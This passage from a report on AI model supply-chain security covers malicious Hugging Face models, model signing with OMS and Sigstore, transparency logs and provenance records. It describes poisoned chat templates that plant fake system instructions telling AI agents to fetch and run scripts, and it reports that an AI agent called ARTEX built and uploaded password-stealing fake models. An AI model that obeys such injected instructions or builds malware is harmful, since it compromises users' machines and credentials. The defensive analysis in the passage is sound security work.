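None of the fakes could have carried Alibaba's signature, but its absence would not have identified them, because the many legitimate versions of Qwen2 that volunteers have compressed or fine-tuned could not have carried it either.

### A publisher who is the attacker

Signatures help least when the publisher intends the harm. On 26 November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, traced them to two accounts. (The title overstates the toll, since the site counts downloads, and one person may download a file several times.)

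The larger campaign consisted of two models advertised as "uncensored". After the weights, each file contained a Windows program for remotely controlling a computer. Software that runs models never reads that part of the file. At first the chat templates were clean and the hidden program did nothing. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account appeared on 22 November and that its owner replaced both templates four days later. From then on, the models opened every reply with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user ran it.

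The second account's three models targeted AI agents. When a message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Loading any of the five models was harmless in itself. For the attack to work, the user had to run the command or have given an agent permission to run commands.

This publisher would have signed the files both before and after changing the templates. A user who verified either signature would have correctly learned that the file came from that account and that nobody else had altered it. Tamper-evident medicine packaging also can't reveal changes made by the manufacturer, but US drug makers have to register with the FDA and admit its inspectors, while almost anyone can open an account on a model hub.

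A signed record would still have helped somewhat. The replacement files had different hashes, so a user who had kept the original hash could have noticed the change and asked why it was made. A signature tied to a real person would also have given investigators a lead. But stopping the attack required someone to examine the templates and the stray data, or to prevent agents from running commands.

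Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this is a minimum because the scan only checked GGUF files for malicious templates and hidden data. It would not have found harmful behavior trained into the weights. Hugging Face soon disabled all five models, but the download count had already reached 2,807, and a copy of one model remained available on another site, Ollama (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

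Two days before the scan, an AI agent had published malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. The agent, called ARTEX and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, uploaded a fake version of Llama that stole passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds later, it tested the fake on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account released a second fake, which contained no weights and drew no warning from the site.

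The account created 13 repositories, most of them for testing or storing stolen data. Hugging Face disabled them all the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. An agent that can build, upload and test a fake model in minutes could also sign it, so a rule that merely required a signature would hardly have slowed it down.

### A model corrupted while being made

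An honest developer can also sign a harmful model without knowing it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper, lists two ways this can happen. The developer may train on poisoned data or use a version of the training software that has a security flaw.

A model altered before signing will still have a valid signature, but the signature narrows the search for the fault. If a harmful model matches its developer's signature and nobody has stolen the key, the fault was there before signing. To find it, the developer needs records of its data and training machines, along with tests of how the finished model behaves.

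### From pickle files to safetensors

Pickle files give attackers a way in that can largely be closed. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to other functions on the computer. Loading the file runs these instructions, so an attacker can add one that starts a malicious program. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using such files on Hugging Face to spread malware that gives them remote control of a computer.

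*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake model from March of that year that was a single 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. The smallest real Qwen2 model is about a gigabyte. Users downloaded the fake 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners flagged it, though some had not finished scanning it.

A safetensors file starts with a list of the blocks of weights it contains, giving the shape and position of each. The rest is numbers, so the loader has no instructions to carry out. The loader also rejects any file that the listed blocks do not fill exactly. Düzgün points out that the attacker of November 2026 therefore could not have attached a program to the end of one.

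Replacing pickle with safetensors resembles replacing capsules with caplets. Both changes remove the part that attackers exploited and protect people who never check anything. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, is closer to a sealed capsule. Versions since 2.6 still open pickle files, but by default they block malicious ones like those in the first fake from the ARTEX agent, according to ThreatRoundup.

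Safetensors doesn't block the other routes, because the chat template, the configuration and any Python code sit in separate files beside the weights. The most popular Qwen2 imitation and the agent's second fake had no weights to convert. The format also doesn't detect harmful changes to the weights themselves, so PoisonGPT's weights would load normally from a safetensors file.

The table lists the entry points described above and assumes that whoever publishes a model signs it.

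| Entry point | Example | What signing shows | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, after release | PoisonGPT's false moon landing | The file differs from the one the developer signed | Software that refuses a file without the expected signature |
| Publisher's name | Fake Privacy Filter | The signer is not OpenAI | A trusted list of which key belongs to whom |
| Chat template | "Uncensored" models of November 2026 | The publisher approved the template, harmful or not | Comparison with the developer's template, and limits on what agents may run |
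| Wrapper and settings | Conjunctive poisoning | A later change, if the signature covers both files | An inventory of every file that affects the output |
| Loading code | Qwen2 imitations that appeared from September 2026 | Who supplied the code | A ban on such code, or a review and an isolated machine |
| Pickle file | Fake Qwen2 of March 2026 | Who supplied the file | Safetensors |
| Training data and machines | Poisoned examples | The fault was there before signing | Records of how the developer made the model, and tests of its behaviour |

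## Signing a model release

A publisher who wants users to be able to detect a swapped template or settings file has to sign every file in the release, not just the weights. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, published the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which covers all the files with one signature. The group's free signing program had reached version 1.0 that April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), written by staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, introduced the format, which works for models of any type and size.

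### From a folder of files to one signature

Suppose an imaginary developer called Harbor releases a chat model with 8 billion weights. Four files of about 4 gigabytes each, known as shards, hold the weights. Three small files hold the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template. Harbor's signing program then works through five steps:

1. It lists every file in the release folder.
2. It computes the hash of each file.
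3. It writes the file names and hashes into a manifest, in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
4. It signs the manifest.
5. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking it in one small file, `model.sig`.

Harbor uploads `model.sig` beside the model. This is a detached signature, so the model files themselves stay exactly as they were. The manifest might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

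```
chat_template.jinja                 e294d061
config.json                         5be01c7a
model-00001-of-00004.safetensors    9c3f7d12
model-00002-of-00004.safetensors    07ad4be8
model-00003-of-00004.safetensors    b1586f90
model-00004-of-00004.safetensors    4420ce3d
tokenizer.json                      d87a1359
```

To verify the release, a user's program first checks that the expected publisher signed the manifest. It then hashes the files on the user's disk, builds a second manifest and compares the two. The signature check is essential because an attacker who replaced the files could also replace the manifest to match. The user has to supply the publisher's key or identity because the program can't determine whose signature to expect, according to the documentation in securesign's *Model Transparency*.

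*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) argues that signatures are useful even to users who already store the hash of each file they download. A stored hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the user stored the hash. If the first download was already altered, the hash will keep matching the altered copy.

If Harbor signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases. If version 2 fixed a flaw in the template, the attacker could pair version 2's weights with version 1's template, and every file would pass. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) raises this objection. Signing the whole release as one large file would prevent such mixing, but a user who needed only part of the release would have to download and hash all of it. A hub may offer the same weights in several formats, and a manifest lets the user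 check only the one they want. A manifest doesn't stop an attacker from serving the whole of version 1, whose signature is still valid.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out that an insider could alter the model between training and publication, and a signature made only at publication would cover the altered version. A second signature at publication is still useful as a record that the publisher approved the release.

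### What verification reports

Red Hat demonstrated the program on a small model from IBM's Granite family. After signing, the check returned "Verification succeeded". Red Hat then deleted the configuration file, and the next check failed with the error "Signature mismatch". The wording is slightly misleading, because the signature on the manifest was still valid but the files no longer matched the manifest. Version 1.1.0 added details about the cause of a mismatch, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

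For Harbor's model, the results would be:

| Event | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes one weight in the third shard | That shard's hash differs | Failure |
| Someone adds a Python file | The file is not in the signed manifest | Failure, unless the user chose to ignore unsigned files |
| Harbor signs first and adds the template later | The template is not in the signed manifest | Failure, with the same exception |
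| Harbor tells the program to ignore the template when signing | The template is on a list of files to skip | Success, whatever the template contains |

The last case is the most dangerous. Since version 1.1.0, the signature file has recorded which files the publisher chose to ignore, and the program can skip them automatically during verification. If Harbor's template is one of them, an attacker could replace it and a user would still see a success message. Some reasons for ignoring files are harmless. IBM, for example, tells users to skip the records that the version-control program Git keeps in the folder. But to find out whether the signature covers the template, a user has to open `model.sig` and check whether the manifest lists it.

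The option to ignore unsigned files is convenient for someone who keeps notes in the model folder, but it would also let an attacker add loading code without causing verification to fail.

A correct signature is useless if the checking program misreports the result. Version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in the command-line program, which could report success and return a success code after verification had failed. An automated system that relied on that success code would have loaded an altered model. An operator can catch this kind of fault by deliberately changing one file and confirming that the system rejects the model.

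### Three ways to hold a key

OMS lets publishers choose how to manage their keys, and the choice determines what a thief has to steal and how the publisher can recover.

The simplest choice is a long-lived key. Harbor creates a key pair once, guards the private key for years and gives users the public key by a reliable route. Anyone who steals the private key can sign altered models that pass every user's check. Harbor may not find out, because these signatures need not appear in any public record. If it does find out, it has to persuade every user to reject the key. Its genuine signatures also come into doubt, because users can't reliably tell which ones it made before the theft. Harbor can keep the key in a hardware device that never releases it, but an intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to make the device sign files.

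In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's software while it was being built, and the company's own process then signed the result. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can happen when a signing key leaks, but the intruders didn't need the key, so changing how the company held it would not have helped.

A larger organisation may prefer a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular key belongs to the organisation. The authority may be a commercial company or a department of the organisation itself. Users only have to trust the authority, so the organisation can replace its key without contacting each of them. If the key is stolen, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects only users whose software checks for revocations. Someone who breaks into the authority can issue certificates in other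 people's names.

The program's default is Sigstore, a free service that replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it works for models:

1. Harbor's release system creates a new key pair and logs in with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. The provider issues a token, a short-lived signed statement of who has logged in.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new key to that identity for about ten minutes.
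4. The release system signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
5. The release system discards the private key.

A user verifies the release by naming the expected identity, such as an email address, and the login provider. The log shows that Harbor signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

With Sigstore there is no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over Harbor's account or release system can obtain genuine signatures until Harbor regains control. Something similar happened to Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software, in December 2024. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, recounts that the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process with valid signed statements of origin. The attackers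 uploaded a later batch, which had no such statements, using a stolen password-like token. The difference didn't stop either batch, but it helped investigators tell the two routes apart.

In November 2026 the security company Chainguard found a flaw that turned brief access into permanent access. Sigstore accepts several kinds of key, including a kind called Ed25519. A program checking an Ed25519 signature, which consists of two values *R* and *s*, tests whether

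*sB* = *R* + *hA*

Here *A* is the signer's public key, *B* is a fixed point on a curve and *h* is a number computed partly from the message. Sigstore failed to reject a public key equal to the point that behaves like zero in this arithmetic. With that key, *hA* is zero for every message, so a single signature with *sB* = *R* is valid for any file.

An attacker with one stolen login token could get a certificate for the degenerate key and a timestamp for the signature. They could then attach the same signature and timestamp to new files indefinitely, as Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Users who have not updated their signature-checking software may still be exposed.

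### How a transparency log works

Sigstore's public record is a transparency log. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter an old one without detection. The log relies on a hash tree (or Merkle tree) to make such changes detectable.

Take a log with eight entries, A to H. The log's software hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Eight hashes become four, then two, then a single value called the root. If *H* is the hash function, the steps on one side of the tree are:

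```
h(AB)   = H( h(A), h(B) )
h(CD)   = H( h(C), h(D) )
h(ABCD) = H( h(AB), h(CD) )
root    = H( h(ABCD), h(EFGH) )
```

Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

To prove that entry C is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h(D), h(AB) and h(EFGH) instead of all eight entries. The user's software hashes C, combines the result with h(D), then h(AB), then h(EFGH), and checks that the final hash matches the published root.

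An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Thirty levels hold 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, so a proof for a log of that size contains 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes, while a list of all the entries' hashes would take up about 34 gigabytes. Harbor can store the proof in `model.sig`, and the signing program checks it automatically.

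### A copy made for one victim

Suppose an attacker takes over Harbor's release account, signs an altered model, and arranges for one hospital to receive it while everyone else gets the genuine release. The hospital's check succeeds because the altered model has a valid signature from the right identity and a valid entry in the log.

If Harbor used a long-lived key, the only evidence of the attack might be on the hospital's computers. With Sigstore, the attacker also has to leave an entry in a public log under Harbor's name. Harbor can discover the attack by checking the log for entries that don't match its own list of releases, so securesign advises publishers to watch the log for their own identity. If Harbor never looks, the entry doesn't help the hospital, just as a broken seal doesn't help if nobody inspects it. The entry also doesn't contain the model, so Harbor would still have to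 find the altered copy to learn what the attacker changed.

The log only makes attacks discoverable, and only if someone is watching it, but Sigstore's supporters sometimes claim that it prevents them. A dishonest employee can still publish models under the company's signature, although Sigstore says that monitoring the log stops this. Google says the public log rules out "split-view" attacks, so that every user gets exactly the same model, but the hospital's case shows that users may still get different versions.

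A dishonest log operator could also show the hospital a log with the extra entry and show Harbor one without it. The two logs would have different roots, so Harbor and the hospital could expose the fraud by comparing roots. Some companies instead run private copies of Sigstore, which keeps their releases confidential but prevents outsiders from monitoring the log.

### The time it takes to hash a model

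Creating or checking the signature itself takes very little time. Almost all the time is spent hashing the weights, because the program has to read every byte.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) timed hashing for models of up to 1.6 billion weights. The largest, GPT2-XL, took up 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. Hashing it on a CPU (a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX) took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, compared with 34 seconds to save the model to a file.

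Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that will run the model anyway. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a hash tree like the log's. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, with the highest figure for the hash function SHA-3 on GPT2-XL. With SHA-256, which many ordinary processors have special instructions to speed up, that GPU was at most 30 times as fast. An NVIDIA A100 was 52 times as fast with SHA-256 on GPT2-XL. Signing took another 9 milliseconds.

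These comparisons somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because the ordinary processor hashed each model sequentially. The OMS program can split large files into pieces and hash several at once. Sentry's hashes also differ from ordinary file hashes, so publishers would have to sign them specially.

For larger models there are only estimates. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimated that hashing 100 gigabytes would take several minutes on an ordinary processor and only seconds on a GPU. They also estimated that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes would take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes, which is faster than the several minutes they first estimated.

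Even several minutes is a modest delay for a single check on arrival, since downloading 100 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than 13 minutes. The delay matters more to an operator who restarts servers many times a day and wants to check the model each time. GPU hashing would help that operator most, and it would also give an attacker less opportunity to swap the weights between the check and their use.

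### Who signs today

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company signs each version just before publication, and the catalog marks it with a "Signed" badge. The signed models include a 131-gigabyte edition of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released those files, but not that they match what Meta trained.

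NVIDIA instructs users to download its certificate from the catalogue's own servers. Someone who controlled those servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and a first-time user would see a successful check. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice the change.

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, and IBM's own login service confirms the signer's identity. IBM's *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental and warns that later versions may break compatibility.

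OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype, tested by Google's model hub Kaggle, in which the hub signs each model during upload using the identity of the uploader's account. Authors do no extra work, so this could produce far more signatures than asking each of them to learn a new tool. However, anyone with a stolen password can upload a signed model, and an intruder who controls the hub could sign in any user's name. An author who signs before uploading avoids the second problem.

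A publisher can upload `model.sig` to Hugging Face like any other file. But when OpenSSF launched the signing program, the site did not show users whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). OpenSSF's July 2025 case study listed NVIDIA's catalogue and Kaggle, but not Hugging Face, as hubs that had integrated OMS. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has since started to check signatures itself.

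The Linux distributions Debian and Fedora have gone further. Nesbitt explains that they build packages on their own machines, from source code that vetted contributors supply, and then sign the results. Their signature therefore shows that a package came from this process, not only who uploaded it. Model hubs are more like code-library sites, which accept uploads from anyone with an account.

### How long a signature can last

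The medicine rule requires packaging that is "distinctive by design", but someone with enough skill and effort can usually imitate it. That kind of skill doesn't help an attacker forge a signature, which requires obtaining the key or the login used to sign, finding a flaw in the checking software, or breaking the underlying mathematics.

A successful forgery is also much worse, because inspection can't distinguish a signature made with a stolen key from a genuine one. With the fake Sudafed, an investigator could list half a dozen differences from the real product. The thief can also sign a thousand altered models as easily as one.

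A signature must resist forgery for as long as people rely on it, which may be many years for a widely used model. The sample key in securesign's documentation uses the elliptic curve P-256, and hardware devices can also use the larger curves P-384 and P-521. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve. Computing *Q* from *d* is easy, but recovering *d* from *Q* on P-256 takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps by the best published general method, far more than any existing computer can perform.

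RSA, an older system that some certificates still use, depends instead on the difficulty of factoring a large number. In September 2026 the public factoring record for RSA challenge numbers rose from 829 bits to 896, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the new record, said that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already required at least 3072 bits in the systems it oversees. The new record is a good reason to retire any remaining 1024-bit keys, but it doesn't make 3072-bit keys breakable.

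On 2 December that year, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies didn't name the systems, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard to solve even with quantum computers.

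Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the curve used by Ed25519, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. He based this partly on the methods the NSA told operators to look for and on its continued acceptance of P-384 and RSA for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, so the advisory would include them even if there were no new attack. Hurst's caution fits the public evidence better, but both recommend moving to new algorithms quickly.

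For signatures, the NSA's preferred replacement is ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (grids of points). A new result about lattices appeared just before the NSA's advisory, but Valsorda called it completely theoretical. He thought the result should increase confidence in ML-DSA, because AI companies were evidently searching for weaknesses and this was the best they had found.

If P-256 were broken in 2030, an attacker could compute Harbor's private key from its public key and sign an altered copy of the 2026 model. Signature checks made before the break would be unaffected. By then, Harbor would need to have re-signed the genuine model with a stronger algorithm, and users' software would have to stop accepting P-256 signatures. Changing the algorithm afterwards doesn't protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, because they can be decrypted once the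 old algorithm is broken.

Re-signing would be fairly easy, because a break in elliptic curves would not break SHA-256. Harbor could add a new signature to the same manifest without changing the model. An old log entry would help show which manifest Harbor had signed before the break, if someone had kept a trustworthy copy of the log's root from that time. Sigstore would also have to replace the keys of its certificate authority and its log.

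securesign's documentation doesn't describe a post-quantum option. As Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, observed of the wider migration, the real measure of readiness is the ability to change algorithms. A publisher who has to sign a model before ML-DSA is available could choose P-384, which Valsorda thinks might be adequate for a while. It should also keep the original files and manifest, so that it can confirm what it is re-signing later.

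## Recording a model's history from training data to derived copies

Harbor's signature shows which files Harbor approved, but not what data Harbor trained the model on or what a volunteer did to the copy that a clinic later downloads. Medicine packaging had a similar gap, because an intact seal doesn't show where a pack has been. The United States and the European Union have since passed laws that require a serial number on each pack of prescription medicine and require companies to record or check it along the way.

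### Tracing medicines by serial number

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires companies to document each change in a medicine's ownership. Its main requirements are in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360eee–1*. With each sale, the seller must give the buyer details of the product, the date and both companies. The seller must also state that it is authorised to trade, received the same documents from the previous owner, and did not knowingly ship a suspect product or falsify the details. Wholesalers must refuse deliveries without these documents, and companies must keep the documents for six years.

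The law gave manufacturers until November 2017 to print a barcode with a serial number on each package. The whole industry had until November 2023 to start exchanging electronic records for each package, so investigators could trace a suspect package back through its owners to the manufacturer.

The EU checks medicine packs mainly at the start and end of the supply chain. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161*, the manufacturer seals the pack and prints a code on it. The code includes a serial number, and the chance of guessing it must be below 1 in 10,000. When a pharmacist scans the code to dispense the pack, a shared database confirms that the code is active and marks it as used, which the regulation calls decommissioning. If a counterfeiter copies one genuine code onto a thousand boxes, only the first box scanned will pass. Wholesalers need to check only the riskier packs,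 such as returns.

Both systems took years to work properly. The FDA put off enforcing the electronic rules for a year, then gave each part of the industry a later deadline. According to the Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025), 4% of wholesalers were getting complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers in June 2024, and 93% were by September 2025. The figure for pharmacies rose from 24% to 70%. The set of companies that answered varied between surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but the 15 that answered every survey showed the same trend.

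The data became fairly accurate too. Eglovitch (2025), in *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline*, reported a median accuracy of 98.5% in a survey of distributors. But about 4 in 10 pharmacies told the Partnership they weren't checking the data they received, and this share hardly changed between surveys. The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives small pharmacies until 27 November 2027 to comply, 14 years after the law was passed.

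The rules took effect in Europe in February 2019, but pharmacies and hospitals were still failing to scan out 26% of packs in September 2023. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) reports that some pharmacists skipped the scan because false alerts delayed their work and annoyed patients. Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation from the organisation that runs the system, reports that by December 2025 users were scanning out 90% of packs and the alert rate had fallen to 0.08%.

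The system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, so an alert rate of 0.08% would produce about 11 million alerts if the rate applies to all of them. The European Medicines Agency, which tracks medicines authorised for the whole EU, confirmed only 11 cases of falsification between 2019 and the Commission's 2024 report. Most alerts come from mistakes such as wrongly uploaded data, faulty scanners and packs scanned out twice. The European Commission concluded that it could not yet measure the system's effect on falsification. A system for checking AI models could have the same problem if harmless changes kept triggering warnings, because operators would learn to ignore them.

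### Signed statements about how a model was made

The AI equivalent of a transaction document is an attestation, a signed statement about how someone made a file. Software developers often write attestations in the in-toto format. Each one identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it, for example that a certain script produced it from certain inputs. The project's owner can also write a policy listing the steps, their order and who may carry out each one, and a program checks the attestations against it.

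Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an OpenSSF framework, grades how hard it is to fake a record of how software was built. At level 1 the developer provides the record, but could have made it up. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3 the service also keeps its signing key away from the developer's build scripts, so a malicious script can't sign a false record. For a model, a level 3 record would be good evidence of which training script ran, but not that the data was clean.

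An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, earlier models and software libraries that went into a model, like the ingredients list on a jar. One common format, CycloneDX, is now an international standard (ECMA-424). If someone finds a flaw in a library, an operator can search the inventories for every model that depends on it. But if whoever fills in the inventory leaves out a dataset, nothing in the file reveals the omission.

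*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that collects attestations automatically. A small program runs beside the training job and hashes every file that goes in or comes out. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that keeps the machine's owner from interfering. This environment also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. When the job ends, the program signs a statement containing the file hashes, the settings and the hash of each input's own statement. A checker can follow these hashes from a released model back to the fine-tuning run, the base model and the dataset. Atlas stores the statements in a transparency log adapted from Sigstore's.

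The researchers tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to the training overhead, but the researchers call these tests preliminary, and both models are small by current standards.

Atlas treats the cloud company, the model hub and the model's producer as possible attackers. It assumes that the people who run the log and check the statements are honest, that the chips have no known flaws, and that everyone guards their keys well. It leaves out physical attacks on the hardware. Large models train mostly on GPUs, but the prototype's protected area is on the main processor, a gap that Spoczynski and colleagues expect newer GPUs to close.

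The Atlas paper also says that the system can reveal when a producer has hidden an input, such as a dataset. That works only if the input passes through a monitored job. A producer could train a model on secret data elsewhere and bring it into Atlas as a starting model. The chain would then begin with a model that has no recorded history, and a strict checker should reject it.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, start from the user's side and assume that many models will arrive with poor records or none. They propose a gate that checks each model's attestations, file format and security scans, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. An organisation using the gate has to trust its own gate and audit log, but not the supplier. They describe how they would measure the gate's overhead, but this is a position paper and has no results yet.

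Tying a claim to a model's hash lets a user verify that the claim belongs to that exact file and find out who signed it. Tan and colleagues say this makes the claim verifiable, but the hash doesn't show whether the claim is true, since a developer can tie a false claim to a hash just as easily as a true one.

### One record, link by link

Suppose Harbor trains its chat model on a billion documents and publishes this record, again with invented hashes:

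```
DATASET
  documents       71c0e9a4
TRAINING RUN
  data in         71c0e9a4
  script          3d5f20b8
  settings        c94b7e16
  weights out     a6138fd2
RELEASE
  weights         a6138fd2
  signed by       Harbor
```

Some of these links are computed, meaning that anyone with the files can recalculate them. Others are only asserted.

| Link | Status | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The documents have the hash 71c0e9a4 | Computed | Hash the dataset again |
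| Harbor removed harmful documents | Asserted | Inspect the data |
| The run lists the same data hash as the dataset | Computed | Compare the two hashes |
| The run used that dataset and no other | Asserted | Trust an attested machine, or repeat or prove the training |
| The run produced weights a6138fd2 | Asserted | The same |
| The released weights match the run's output | Computed | Hash the released files |
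| Harbor approved the release | Computed | Verify the signature |

The link between the data and the weights is the weakest part of the record. Harbor could train on a different dataset and still record the hash 71c0e9a4, and every hash would match. If the training ran in a trusted execution environment, users would have to trust the chip maker and the software that recorded the run instead of Harbor's word.

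### Proving what was in a dataset

Harbor may want to keep its dataset private but still answer questions about it. A newspaper might ask whether Harbor trained on a particular article. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* proposes cryptographic proofs that an item was or was not in the training data.

The simplest kind uses the same type of hash tree as a transparency log, with documents as the entries. Harbor publishes the root, 71c0e9a4, and can then use an inclusion proof of less than a kilobyte to prove that the article is in the dataset.

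Harbor can prove that an article is absent only if it sorted the document hashes before building the tree. Suppose the article's hash begins 5a. Harbor shows that two entries beginning 59 and 5c are neighbours, so there is no entry between them, where the article's hash would be. This takes two inclusion proofs, which total just under 2 kilobytes. The proof also depends on Harbor having sorted the whole tree correctly, since otherwise the article could be elsewhere in it. A variant of the tree avoids this weakness by giving every possible hash a fixed position.

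These proofs take little computation, but they only detect exact copies. If Harbor's copy of the article has one extra space, its hash is different, and Harbor can truthfully prove that the original is absent. The proofs also apply only to the dataset behind the published root, so they don't show that Harbor trained on that dataset.

### Proving a training run

The most direct way to check a model's training is to repeat part of it, as Jia and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves regular checkpoints and a list of the training examples used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, retrains from the earlier checkpoint on the listed examples, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

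If Harbor saves a checkpoint after each of 1,000 training intervals, a verifier who repeats 10 randomly chosen intervals does about 1% of the original work. If Harbor faked 100 of the intervals, the verifier has about a 65% chance of catching at least one. If Harbor used poisoned data in one interval, the chance of catching it is only 1%. So spot checks are much better at exposing a developer who skipped most of the training than one who added a few bad examples.

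The match also can't be exact, because computers round after each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and different chips use different orders. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which a forger can exploit. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false training records that passed the check and took less computation than real training.

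A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for spot checks. The developer turns the training calculation into a long series of equations and produces a short proof that all of them hold, without revealing the data or the weights. Producing the proof is slow, however. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a model with 10 million weights. Harbor's model has 800 times as many weights and would need a huge number of training steps.

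Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such proofs computationally prohibitive for large models. They add that researchers have mostly proved simple properties, such as whether the training included certain data, and that more nuanced safety training is hard to put in a form a proof can cover. Even a perfect proof would confirm only that Harbor followed the stated procedure on the stated data.

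Few developers discuss any of these methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of model provenance techniques in the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The developers may still keep records that their reports leave out. NVIDIA and IBM, whose models are among the ten, both sign models.

### When users change the model

A model, unlike a sealed pill, often changes after its release. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues note in *Ghost Hunt* that individuals upload most of these models and that users have downloaded some millions of times.

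The closest equivalent in medicine to a derived copy of a model is a repackaged product, which a company has legally moved into a new pack. A US repackager must keep records linking its new serial numbers to the manufacturer's. In the EU, the company must first check the old seal and code, and if it replaces the code, it must decommission the old one.

Someone who modifies a model can do much the same. A volunteer who compresses Harbor's model first verifies Harbor's signature, then publishes a signed record with the new files:

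```
this model      e07b42c1
parent          a6138fd2
change          quantization to 4 bits, tool version 2.3
signed by       the volunteer
```

The parent's hash leads back to Harbor's record, so a user can see the model's stated history. But Harbor hasn't approved the new copy, and it ran its safety tests on different weights. The volunteer could also have named the wrong parent or made a second change without listing it.

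How far a user can check the link depends on the change:

| Change | Harbor's signature | Can a user confirm the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to another file format | No longer matches | Yes, by running the same converter |
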